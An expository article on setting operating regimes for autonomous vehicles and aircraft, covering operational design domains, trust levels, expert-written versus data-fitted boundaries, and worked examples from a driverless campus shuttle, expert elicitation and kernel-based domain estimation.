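# Setting operating regimes for deployed autonomous systems: expert specification and learned boundaries

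## What an operating regime is, and the two ways to draw its boundary

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step. Almost all such systems are restricted to an operating regime, which is the set of conditions under which they may act on their own and how much they may do under those conditions. Engineers can specify the regime's boundary from what they know about the system, or compute it from records of the system at work. Cars, aircraft and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user) all raise the problem of where to set this boundary, and the example of one small bus illustrates most of it.

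In June 2018 Mcity, a research partnership at the University of Michigan, began carrying students and staff around a loop of about a mile in two driverless shuttles from the French firm NAVYA. A safety conductor aboard each shuttle could take over with a hand-held controller. The shuttles went no faster than 12 miles per hour, ran on weekdays from nine to three, and stayed in the garage during snow or heavy rain. Conductors considered rain heavy, and shut the service down, once the windshield wipers had to run continuously.

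According to *Mcity Driverless Shuttle* (Mcity, 2018), the operators set the rain limit because they wanted the conductor to have a good view of the road at all times. The sensors could work in a wide variety of weather. If the shuttle ran without a conductor, that reason would disappear, and somebody would have to work out a new limit from what the sensors and brakes can do. The new limit might be stricter or looser than the old one.

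Software updates can also change the limit. Gopal (2025), in *Aurrigo updates airport autonomous vehicle software for wet weather*, reports the company's claim that a new algorithm for telling raindrops from objects lets its baggage vehicle work in up to 50 mm of rain an hour. Although the company is describing its own product, the example shows why there is no single safe rain limit for driverless vehicles. Each limit applies to a particular system and software version, and depends on whether a person is watching.

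### What an ODD contains

Road-vehicle engineers call the conditions part of an operating regime the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from J3016, SAE International's vocabulary of driving automation, which Shakeri (2024) quotes in full in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The Michigan shuttle's ODD required a mapped loop with no gradient above 10 percent, other traffic at no more than 25 miles per hour, and no heavy rain.

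The operational domain, by contrast, is the set of conditions the system actually meets. A cloudburst at noon is part of the shuttle's operational domain whether or not anyone planned for it. Shakeri objects that J3016 never relates the operational domain to the ODD, and defines the ODD as a subset of it. ISO (2022), the international standards body, distinguishes two kinds of operational domain in its draft standard 34503. The "target operational domain" covers the real-world conditions a vehicle may experience in deployment, some of them perhaps outside the ODD, and the "current operational domain" covers the conditions at this moment. ISO also acknowledges in the draft that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may encounter, and therefore calls for an objective boundary and a fallback when the vehicle crosses it.

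On the shuttle, a conductor compared current conditions with the ODD by glancing at the wipers. A vehicle with nobody aboard has to make that comparison itself. If conditions fall outside the ODD, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, such as a safe stop, for a system that can no longer continue. Michigan's vehicle code requires the same whenever the operator cannot take control.

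Sources differ on what being outside the ODD means. *Narrow frame provides safety*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, counts any operation outside the ODD as unsafe. Heyn et al. (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, make the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee any level of safety for the system's behaviour there. The weaker claim seems right, because the shuttle might have operated safely in a downpour even though nobody had guaranteed that it would.

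An ODD has two parts, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the taxonomy and the ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their permitted ranges. ISO's draft sorts the parameters into scenery (roads, junctions, gradients), environmental conditions (rain, temperature, light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The ontology specifies how parameters relate to each other, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

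Two examples in the ISO draft, put together, show why ranges alone are not enough. One vehicle can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour. Another may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h when it rains. Suppose a single vehicle has both limits, and write $v$ for its speed in km/h and $r$ for the rain in mm per hour. The taxonomy is then a rectangle:

$$X = \{(v, r) : 0 \le v \le 70,\ 0 \le r < 2.5\}$$

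The ontology adds one relation, that $v \le 40$ whenever $r > 0$, and the ODD is the part of $X$ where the relation holds. At 60 km/h in a drizzle of 1 mm an hour, the vehicle is outside the ODD, even though its speed and the rain are each within range. Checking each parameter separately would miss this. With many parameters, Christensen and colleagues likewise keep only the points of $X$ that satisfy every relation.

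The wiper rule is much cruder, since the shuttle either runs or doesn't. It also does not meet the ISO draft's call for an objective measurement of each attribute, because two conductors can disagree about whether the wipers "need" to run continuously. The rule does combine how hard it is raining with how long, and the draft allows such time limits (one of its examples is a boundary at two minutes of heavy rain). A conductor could also apply the rule from where they stood, without the rain gauge that a boundary in exact millimetres would require.

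### How much a system may do unasked

A trust level is a grade that fixes which actions a system may take without a person's approval, as distinct from where and when it may operate. On its usual loop in a light drizzle, the shuttle at a low trust level would wait for the conductor's approval before entering each junction. At a higher level, it would drive the whole loop and call on the conductor only when something blocked the way. At a still higher level, there would be no conductor aboard. The road and weather are the same in all three cases, so the ODD can be the same too.

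A full description therefore needs both the level of automation and the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines a driving automation feature by its level and, where it has one, its ODD. Fraunhofer writes the two as a pair, as in "Level 4, geo-fenced campus". *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) also treats them separately and adds technological readiness as a further dimension.

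The SAE scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation, with an unlimited ODD). Through Level 2, a driver supervises. At Level 3, the system drives while a person stands ready to take over, and from Level 4 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), distinguishes three levels: assistance to humans (Level 1), cooperation and collaboration between humans and AI (Level 2), and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (Level 3). Level 3 is set out in a proposed text that was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

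A trust level, as the term is used here, is a permission that whoever grants it can withdraw without changing the system's design. Neither scale is quite a trust level in this sense. An SAE level, for example, describes how engineers have divided the driving between person and machine. The difference matters more for software agents, where the same program may be allowed to read files on its own but not to delete them.

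The two questions are separate, but their answers depend on each other. The shuttle's rain limit existed because a conductor was aboard, so raising the trust level and removing the conductor would have meant reconsidering the limit, even though it seemed to be only about weather. Anyone who changes one half of an operating regime has to recheck the other.

### Expert-specified and learned boundaries

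People write an expert-specified boundary from engineering knowledge and hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, traces such limits to two weaknesses. The vehicle may fail to understand its surroundings, as when low sun blinds a camera, or it may be unable to act reliably, as when water on the road lengthens its stopping distance. For the shuttle, an engineer would list how rain affects the sensors, the brakes and the conductor's view, estimate the intensity at which each effect becomes unacceptable, and set the limit at the lowest estimate. The engineer can do this before the shuttle carries any passengers, and each limit has a stated reason that others can dispute.

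Expert specification works less well where conditions interact. Christensen and colleagues note that the range of a single parameter can be obvious, while the relations between parameters are sometimes almost impossible to state beforehand, especially for a process as complex as weather. An engineer may know that wet asphalt and dusk each make pedestrians harder to see, but it is hard to determine without testing how much worse the combination is at 12 miles per hour on this particular loop.

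A learned boundary is computed from recorded conditions or outcomes. Mcity could have put a rain gauge on each shuttle and logged rain, light and speed for every trip. From those records, an algorithm could mark out the conditions in which the shuttle had already driven. If the log also included outcomes, such as each time the conductor had to take over, the algorithm could look for the conditions in which the driving went well. These two boundaries can differ because a shuttle may have driven often in dangerous conditions, and a boundary fitted to conditions alone will not show that they are dangerous.

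Data can contain interactions that nobody thought to write down, and a boundary learned from them can move as records accumulate. But the shuttle's conductors stopped the service in heavy rain, so its log would contain almost nothing about heavy rain. A boundary fitted to that log would be a more precise number, but it would fall roughly where the wiper rule had already put it. It would look like independent confirmation of the rule, but it wouldn't be, because the rule limited what the log could contain.

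Most real boundaries mix the two approaches to varying degrees. NAVYA gave Mcity the limits on temperature, gradient and payload. Mcity then used 500 hours of testing before launch to examine the conditions that were harder to describe. Its staff ran a shuttle round a closed track past a cyclist, pedestrians and cars coming from several directions, repeated the runs in evening light, and saw no significant difference in performance. This is a mild mixture because people still wrote the limits, informed by the measurements, and nobody fitted a boundary to the results. Hawkins recommends continuing this way once the vehicle is in service, starting with a coarse ODD and adding detail where operating experience shows the vehicle to be sensitive.

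Boundaries that look purely computed also depend on judgement. Christensen and colleagues describe their method as fully automatic once someone has supplied certain documented inputs. One is a "false-exclusion budget", which limits how often the boundary may exclude conditions that belong inside it, and no algorithm can determine how large that budget should be.

### The two errors, and who pays for them

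However people draw it, a boundary can be wrong in two directions. A false inclusion lets the system act in a condition where it is not safe enough. A false exclusion keeps it out of a condition it could have handled safely. For the shuttle on a wet afternoon the possibilities are these:

| | The shuttle is safe enough in this rain | The shuttle is not safe enough in this rain |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule allows service** | Correct: riders get their trip | False inclusion: riders and people on the road face a risk nobody should have accepted |
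| **The rule stops service** | False exclusion: riders walk or wait for no good reason | Correct: the stop avoids the danger |

Suppose the shuttle is safe enough in rain of up to 6 mm an hour. A limit of 2.5 mm then produces false exclusions between 2.5 and 6 mm, and a limit of 10 mm produces false inclusions between 6 and 10 mm. If the rule depends only on rain, moving the limit reduces one error only by risking more of the other. In practice, nobody knows the true threshold, which also depends on a decision about how much risk of harm is acceptable.

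A false inclusion first endangers the people in and around the vehicle. The shuttle's riders were university members and their guests, who rode under research rules on informed consent. A cyclist on the same road had not consented, and the only notice was roadside signs reading "Driverless Vehicle". If there is a crash, the operator also faces liability and perhaps the end of the project.

A false exclusion leaves riders without transport and the operator with idle vehicles. Mcity built a website and an app to tell passengers quickly when service was suspended. The exclusion can also harm people who never hear of it, if would-be riders travel by a more dangerous means instead.

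A single storm can lead to both errors. In May 2026, heavy rain left at least one of the robotaxi company Waymo's driverless cars stranded in floodwater, according to OECD's *Waymo Suspends Driverless Car Services in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). The pause in service that followed will have prevented some trips that the cars could have made safely.

Both errors are hard to detect from operating records. The shuttle doesn't run during a false exclusion, so there is no evidence of how it would have coped. A false inclusion usually goes unnoticed because even a shuttle that is not safe enough will complete most of its loops without hitting anyone. An operator can therefore learn rather little from months of uneventful rides about whether the limit is in the right place. The operator also loses service whenever rain stops the shuttle but may never see a crash, which gives it some reason to set the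 limit too generously.

ISO's draft nevertheless lets the manufacturer decide where to place the boundary, so outsiders need a way to check the manufacturer's reasoning. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The ODD describes much of that environment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which centres on the safety-case approach.

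## Writing the boundary from expert judgement

Mcity would have needed a new rain limit to run its shuttle without a conductor. It had no records of conductorless trips from which to derive one, so people who understood the brakes, the sensors and the road would have had to set it. Nearly every operating regime starts this way, because a system has no operating history until somebody decides where it may operate.

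### The order of the work

Procedures for writing a boundary differ in their details, but most follow roughly this order:

1. Describe the intended use: who rides, where, how fast, and what people do when the system stops. Aviation engineers call this description a concept of operations.
2. List the parameters that could matter, starting from a standard taxonomy.
3. Run a hazard analysis to find out which parameters can contribute to harm, and how.
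4. Set a limit for each parameter that matters.
5. Write down the assumption behind each limit.
6. Tighten the limits wherever nobody can show that the system is safe.

Standard taxonomies give engineers an initial list of conditions to consider. The British Standards Institution published one for automated driving, PAS 1883, in 2020. It has the same three branches as ISO 34503, which was finalized in 2023. OpenODD, a project of the automotive standards association ASAM, adds a machine-readable format so that a simulator can check whether a test scenario lies inside the ODD. A taxonomy may list fog as a condition, but it doesn't specify how much fog a particular shuttle can handle.

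Aviation has no equivalent list, and Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) doubt that one taxonomy could serve every kind of aviation system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes their procedure, which comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Developers divide the system's surroundings into layers and search each layer for things that could affect the system, then consult specialists and existing standards to fill the gaps.

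Practitioners differ in whether they start from the intended use or from the ODD. One of the people Heyn et al. interviewed starts with the use the customer wants, explores where it would take place, and derives the ODD from the findings. Another starts with an initial ODD, limits the uses to those that fit, and widens both as the team learns what the system can do. Starting from the ODD keeps early versions close to known capabilities, but the resulting vehicle may not be able to do the job customers want.

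### Finding the hazards

Hazard analysis and risk assessment for cars usually follows ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. Engineers list hazardous events and rate each one for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether someone could still avoid the harm). The combined rating determines how rigorously they must guard against the event.

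If the shuttle brakes too late for a cyclist in heavy rain, for example, severity depends mostly on speed, and exposure depends on how often the shuttle, a cyclist and heavy rain coincide. Controllability depends on who can still react. A conductor might stop the shuttle in time, but without one only the cyclist can react, so the controllability rating gets worse when the conductor leaves.

Excluding heavy rain from the ODD removes most of the exposure, but also some of the service. One practitioner in the study by Heyn et al. proposed using exposure estimates from the hazard analysis to decide what the ODD should contain. Before launch, those estimates come from weather records, traffic counts and guesswork.

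ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can work perfectly and still detect a cloud of raindrops instead of a cyclist. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Once developers know that a scenario is hazardous, they can improve the design or exclude the scenario from the ODD. The only thing they can do directly about unknown hazardous scenarios is try to find as many as possible through analysis, simulation and test driving.

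Experts can't set limits on conditions nobody has thought of, but they can keep the whole regime small. A vehicle on a mapped one-mile loop at 12 miles per hour meets fewer unforeseen conditions than one in a city at 40, and those it does meet are less likely to kill someone. This is the main reason for the last step in the list.

### A rain limit from braking distance and sensor range

Suppose the engineers adopt the rule that a conductorless shuttle must always be able to stop within the distance at which its sensors reliably detect a person. Write $v$ for speed, $t$ for the delay between detection and braking, $a$ for deceleration on a wet road, and $m$ for the gap the shuttle should leave in front of the person. The distance it needs is

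$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Rain shortens the range of the sensors. Let the range fall exponentially with the rain intensity $r$, from $R_0$ in dry air, so that $R(r) = R_0 e^{-kr}$. The limit is the intensity at which the range has shrunk to $D$:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{R_0}{D}$$

Only the speed below belongs to the real shuttle. The other values are illustrative.

| Quantity | Value | Assumption behind it |
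|---|---|---|
| Speed $v$ | 5.36 m/s (12 mph) | The shuttle never exceeds its usual top speed |
| Delay $t$ | 1.0 s | The software confirms a detection before braking |
| Wet deceleration $a$ | 2.0 m/s² | Good tyres, no standing water |
| Gap $m$ | 3 m | Enough to allow for errors in position |
| Dry range $R_0$ | 40 m | Holds for a person in dark clothing |
| Loss rate $k$ | 0.05 per mm/h | The same in drizzle and in a downpour |

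The shuttle needs 5.4 m for the delay, 7.2 m for braking and 3 m for the gap, or 15.6 m in all. The range falls to 15.6 m at a rain intensity of 18.9 mm an hour, so that is the limit.

This limit is too high because the calculation also assumes that the person stands still, an assumption missing from the table. If a cyclist rides towards the shuttle at 5 m/s without braking, they cover 18.4 m in the 3.7 seconds the shuttle takes to stop. That raises the distance needed to 34.0 m and lowers the limit to 3.3 mm an hour, less than a fifth of the first limit.

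The assumptions also affect each other. If worn tyres reduce the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the limit for a stationary person falls only from 18.9 to 16.0 mm an hour. For the oncoming cyclist, however, the shuttle then needs 40.8 m of sensing range, more than its sensors have even in dry air, so it can't run on a wet road at 12 miles per hour at all. At 8 miles per hour, it can run in rain of up to 7.3 mm an hour. Examining tyres and cyclists separately would miss this effect. Because the limit depends on speed, it makes sense to write the boundary as a relation between speed and rain instead of a single number for rain.

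### Getting a defensible number from a panel

The loss rate $k$ is probably the least certain value in the table. Until someone tests these sensors in rain, the engineers can only ask people who have worked with similar ones, and those people will disagree. If they decide on a value in a meeting, it may just be the view of whoever is most senior or spoke first. It is better to ask each person separately for a best guess and an interval, since two people can both guess 0.05 when one is almost sure that $k$ is at most 0.06 and the other thinks it could be 0.1.

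The analyst then has to combine the experts' answers. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes the classical model, the best-known method for combining answers according to the experts' measured performance. Each expert answers the real question and a set of test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For the shuttle, experts might be tested on the measured range of another lidar in rain of 10 mm an hour. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.

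These percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should capture the true values with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. Let $s$ be the proportions that actually land in each bin over $N$ test questions. The mismatch is

$$I(s, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and the expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. For reasonably large $N$, the quantity $2N \cdot I(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, from which the analyst can read off the score. A separate information score rewards narrow intervals. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

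Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For Ana, the true values fall into the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. Ben is overconfident. Six of the ten true values lie outside his intervals, three on each side, and his score is about 0.002. Even if Ben's intervals earn him three times Ana's information score, she ends up with roughly 150 times his weight. (With only ten questions the chi-squared approximation is rough, but no reasonable correction would rescue Ben.)

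Performance weighting is hard to compare with a plain average, because organisations convene expert panels when nobody can measure the quantity they want. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore compares the two methods on the test questions. For each of 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, it computes the weights from 80 percent of the test questions and scores the weighted panel on the remaining 20 percent, over all such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

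That is respectable evidence, though it comes partly from the method's inventor. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panels were somewhat worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but scored better overall because their intervals were much narrower. Someone setting a rain limit mostly needs to know how bad the sensors might be, and may reasonably prefer a wider interval that is wrong less often. A sensible approach is to compute both weightings and examine the problem more closely if they lead to different limits.

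The panel's output is a distribution, so the engineers still have to decide how cautious to be. If the combined 95th percentile for $k$ were 0.08, using it instead of 0.05 would lower the limit with the oncoming cyclist from 3.3 to 2.0 mm an hour. A panel can only improve the answers to the questions it is asked, so if nobody thinks of the cyclist, the formula will be wrong however carefully the opinions about $k$ are weighted.

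### What happens to a condition nobody listed

A restrictive definition allows a system to operate only in the conditions listed, while a permissive definition allows it to operate in all conditions except those listed. If the engineers forget to list a condition, the system may therefore operate in it only under the permissive definition.

Suppose the experts defining a shuttle's operating conditions forget to mention fog. Under a restrictive definition, which excludes anything not listed, the shuttle stays in the garage on foggy mornings, riders complain, and somebody looks into whether fog is a problem. Under a permissive definition, which allows anything not listed, the shuttle drives into the fog, and the mistake can go unnoticed until there is a crash. Restrictive definitions are therefore safer, but they exclude more conditions that the shuttle could handle.

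But no definition can be restrictive about everything. Operating conditions always have properties that no engineer has listed, such as the pollen count, and a rule that forbade all of them would never let the shuttle run. In the format of Werner and colleagues, which they adapted from ISO 34503, each row of a table marks an attribute and its values as included or excluded. Attributes without a row are assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers must check this assumption afterwards. The format is thus restrictive about the values of listed attributes but permissive about unlisted attributes. Their example has no row for time of day. This is probably harmless, because the system finds other aircraft by radio and satellite positioning, but it would be a serious omission for a system that relied on cameras.

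In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants both where the boundaries of the intended domain lie and what the system should not be used for. The second question is useful because the first rarely has a complete answer.

### How aviation divides the domain

Aircraft designers have recorded operating limits for decades, but EASA considers this practice too informal for systems that learn from data. In its March 2024 guidance, the agency asks for two descriptions. The operational domain covers the conditions in which the whole system should work. The ODD covers the conditions for the machine-learning part alone, in finer detail, because developers use it to select training data and later to monitor the system's inputs in flight.

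The term "operational domain" can easily mislead readers from the car industry. EASA uses it for something close to what car engineers call an operational design domain (ODD), whereas Shakeri uses it for the conditions a vehicle actually meets.

EASA does not specify how to write the two descriptions, and the DLR framework is an attempt to do so. Werner and colleagues start from the concept of operations, write the operational domain as a table, work out which functions the machine-learning parts perform, and then derive an ODD for each of those parts. They try this on PYCASX, an experimental program that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress advice that would otherwise take up too much onboard memory.

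Altitude is one example of the derivation. The whole system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the network that advises pilots to climb or descend needs only the difference in height between two aircraft, so that difference replaces absolute altitude in its ODD. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, and the network covers encounters up to 60 seconds ahead, so two aircraft closing at full rate can start 10,000 feet apart, which is the limit in the table. The same arithmetic gives the table's limit of about 122,000 feet for the network that advises turns, since two aircraft flying at each other, each at 600 knots, close 20 nautical miles in a minute.

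These limits are good in that an outsider can reconstruct them, but some of the assumptions are weaker. The ODD assumes that pilots react in zero seconds, in line with earlier research, although the concept of operations requires them to check that the advice is safe before following it. If that check took five seconds, the two aircraft could lose more than 800 feet of vertical separation in that time. Still, the ODD lists the assumption in its own row, where a reviewer can find it and object.

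MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning for aviation, had described the same collision-avoidance problem with a shorter list of six numerical ranges. Werner and colleagues point out that none of these restricts the type of aircraft, so a training set could include helicopters. In their own assessment, the framework fully meets eight of eleven EASA requirements and partly meets the other three. Those requirements concern whether the developers have produced the right documents, so meeting them does not show that PYCASX would be safe inside the resulting boundary.

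They add that it remains unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD computed from collected data. They assume that the ODD must come from requirements, and use existing datasets only to find attributes they had overlooked, since a dataset may not represent operating conditions. Even so, their ODD has a column for the distribution of each parameter's values, and most of that column stays blank until someone collects the data.

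Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, work through an example in which the experts get several things wrong. It begins with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. Speed here is a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. For a machine-learning component that works during takeoff, the engineers specify

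$$0 \le \text{Mach} \le 0.4, \qquad -1{,}300 \text{ ft} \le \text{altitude} \le 15{,}000 \text{ ft}$$

Heavily loaded cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. The Mach 0.4 limit alone doesn't show whether the engineers meant to exclude these aircraft or overlooked a requirement. If they overlooked one, they will find out in service, when the domain as operated extends to Mach 0.5.

There is also too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and another part of the component has to handle the lower airfields. In this last step of the procedure, the team excludes a region because it lacks evidence about it, even though the model might have worked there.

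The missing parameter is harder to deal with. The speed of sound rises with air temperature, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number on a hot day. A specification with only altitude and speed relies on temperatures in service resembling those in the training data. In the example, the model receives Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, well inside both limits, but gives an output suited to Mach 0.225. Checking the inputs against the specification can't catch this, because every listed value is in range. Kaakai and colleagues conclude that the main protection is a thorough search for parameters during development, though a monitor may sometimes detect that the output is out of range.

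EASA's newer proposal makes this search more important. Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, published on 3 June 2026, extends the framework to advanced automation and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). EASA's announcement mentions no change to either domain. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the proposal's opening chapters, the proposal keeps the division between system and machine-learning part and treats the pair as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor can trace each line of ordinary software to its requirements, but for a trained network would instead establish that an output occurred inside the declared boundary. If that summary is right, forgetting a parameter such as temperature would weaken the assessment as well as the boundary.

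### Lost assumptions and unforeseen combinations

The procedure assumes that the people who understand the system take part and write down their assumptions. Heyn et al. investigated whether this happens. They interviewed 13 people for about an hour each: seven from suppliers of driver-assistance and automated-driving technology, four from car makers, one from a research company and one from the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of the 13 then met as a focus group and voted on the problems raised in the interviews.

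Undocumented assumptions were among the problems the group confirmed. Teams inevitably guessed at the conditions a function would face, but they did not label their guesses as such, so later engineers could not tell assumptions from facts. A typical assumption was that some measured quantity behaves linearly. The constant loss rate $k$ in the rain example is a similar simplification, and without the third column of the table, the next team would take it for a property of the sensor.

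The function developers, who write the perception and control software, often had no part in defining the conditions, although they are the people most likely to know, for example, that the lidar behaves oddly in drizzle. Those who wrote the requirements frequently had no direct contact with those who implemented them, and phrases such as "good weather conditions" meant different things to different readers. One row of DLR's table has the same weakness, excluding "adverse" weather without defining it. When developers discovered during the work that the conditions had changed, they often had no way to ask whether the change was acceptable.

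The practitioners also had no accepted way to tell when an ODD was complete. Werner and colleagues define completeness as having no safety-relevant attribute missing, and rely on specialists to judge it. The definition is clear, but applying it requires knowing which attributes are missing. In the supplier study, developers were unsure of the real conditions, so they tended to set overly strict ODDs and widen them in small steps as they proved each extension safe. This led to long development times or overly cautious systems.

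This is a small study. A problem counted as confirmed if a majority of four people agreed, and all four had already been interviewed. The study appeared before ISO 34503 was final, so every interviewee's complaint about the lack of a standard may apply less now. But a standard taxonomy does not get the software developers involved, and there is no obvious reason to think the organisational problems have gone away.

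Even a well-run team would struggle with combinations. The operational domain of PYCASX has 37 rows, which make 666 pairs and 7,770 triples. Most of these are irrelevant (longitude has nothing to do with turn rate, for example), but someone has to identify the ones that matter. Experts tend to find interactions that follow from a formula they already have, such as the one between speed and rain in the shuttle example. They are less likely to find one that depends on the inner workings of a trained network.

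Once the team has found an interaction between parameters, it has to write it down. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their tables can't express a limit on one parameter that depends on another, only the union of all permitted ranges. If a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, such a table would allow 70 km/h in rain, which is a false inclusion. A cap of 40 km/h in all weather would remove the error but slow the vehicle down on dry days. The team could also write separate tables for dry and wet roads, which works well, but only for interactions somebody has already noticed.

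## Fitting the boundary to the conditions on record

A log of trips can also contain interactions that no expert has noticed. If a shuttle has always slowed on wet evenings, its records will include wet evenings and fast trips, but no fast trips on wet evenings. An algorithm can treat each record as a point, with one coordinate for rain, another for speed and so on, and compute the region the points occupy. Statisticians call this one-class estimation, because all or nearly all of the examples belong to one class, the conditions that occurred.

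Fitting the boundary to recorded conditions is attractive for systems that rely on machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly use machine learning where nobody can specify the operational domain well, which is where experts will have the most trouble writing a boundary. Kaakai and colleagues had already described operational design domains in terms of data, but in their example engineers still chose the ranges.

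### Boxes, hulls and holes

The simplest region is a box that runs from the smallest to the largest recorded value of each parameter. Like separate range checks, it ignores relations between parameters. If the log covers everything allowed for the vehicle limited to 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, the box still accepts 60 km/h in a drizzle of 1 mm an hour.

A convex hull fits more tightly. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. One edge of the hull runs from 70 km/h in the dry to 40 km/h at the vehicle's rain limit of 2.5 mm an hour, so at 1 mm an hour the hull allows up to 58 km/h. It excludes 60 km/h in the drizzle but includes 55 km/h, which is still 15 km/h too fast.

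Hulls do even worse when the region has a hole in it. Suppose a drone flies well with its rotors turning slowly or quickly, but its frame resonates at a speed in between, which its pilots have learned to avoid. The hull of the recorded rotor speeds is one unbroken interval that includes the resonant speed, and more records will not help, because a convex shape cannot have a hole. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which all the points lie on a circle and their hull includes the whole empty interior.

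### A kernel on every record

Christensen and colleagues, at DLR, build the region from the individual records instead. They place a kernel on each one, a smooth bump that equals 1 at the record and fades with distance. For a single parameter $x$, a record at $x_i$ and a kernel of width $\sigma_i$, the height of the bump is

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The bumps combine into one score, the affinity, which lies between 0 and 1:

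$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The affinity has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, but it is not a probability. A condition belongs to the region if its affinity reaches a threshold.

Suppose a drone has flown twice, in winds of 4 and 6 m/s, and both kernels have a width of 1 m/s.

| Wind (m/s) | Kernel at 4 | Kernel at 6 | Affinity |
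|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.135 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.845 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.611 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 0.136 |
| 9 | 0.000004 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the region runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 m/s. It extends 1.2 m/s beyond the strongest wind in which the drone has flown, and it includes 5 m/s, where the drone has never flown. If the frame resonated at 5 m/s, the kernels would have covered the hole just as the hull does. Kernels preserve a hole only when it is wide compared with them, so the result depends heavily on how DLR sets their widths.

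The current version of the method computes them from the spacing of the records. Let $N$ be the number of records, $d_i$ the distance from record $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\tilde d$ the median of those distances. Apart from a tiny minimum that keeps the arithmetic stable, and with the constants used in most of the experiments, the rule is

$$\sigma_i^2 = \tilde d^{\,2} \, \ln N \; e^{-d_i/\tilde d}$$

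For the two drone flights, this gives a width of 1.01 m/s, so the example is close to what the method would choose. A third flight in a wind of 12 m/s would get a kernel only 0.47 m/s wide, while the kernels at 4 and 6 m/s would widen to 1.27 m/s. Many density estimates do the opposite and widen the kernels where data are sparse. DLR reasons that an isolated record is more likely to be an outlier. This is cautious, but it means a rare condition adds little to the region even when its record is sound.

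Before computing any widths, the algorithm removes duplicates, including records that differ by less than the instruments can resolve. Repetition would otherwise inflate the region. If the log contained the 6 m/s flight ten times, and the widths stayed at 1, the affinity at 8 m/s would rise from 0.136 to 0.77 and the drone could fly there, although nobody had learned anything new about 8 m/s. In one of DLR's tests, duplicates cut the overlap between the computed region and the duplicate-free one to 0.685, and removing them restored it to 0.936. (Overlap here means the area the two regions share, divided by the area that either covers.)

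The log may also come with points known to be outside the ODD. The algorithm checks the affinity at each of these points. If it is above a set limit, the algorithm shrinks the kernel that contributes most and checks again, until every outside point is below the limit. Suppose an engineer declares 8 m/s outside the ODD and sets the limit at 0.05. Halving the variance of the kernel at 6 m/s lowers the affinity at 8 m/s from 0.136 to 0.019, and the upper edge of the region moves from 7.2 to 6.8 m/s. But the kernel shrinks on both sides, so the affinity at 5 m/s also falls, from 0.845 to 0.751. The procedure guarantees only that the listed points are excluded, and the region may still include conditions between them.

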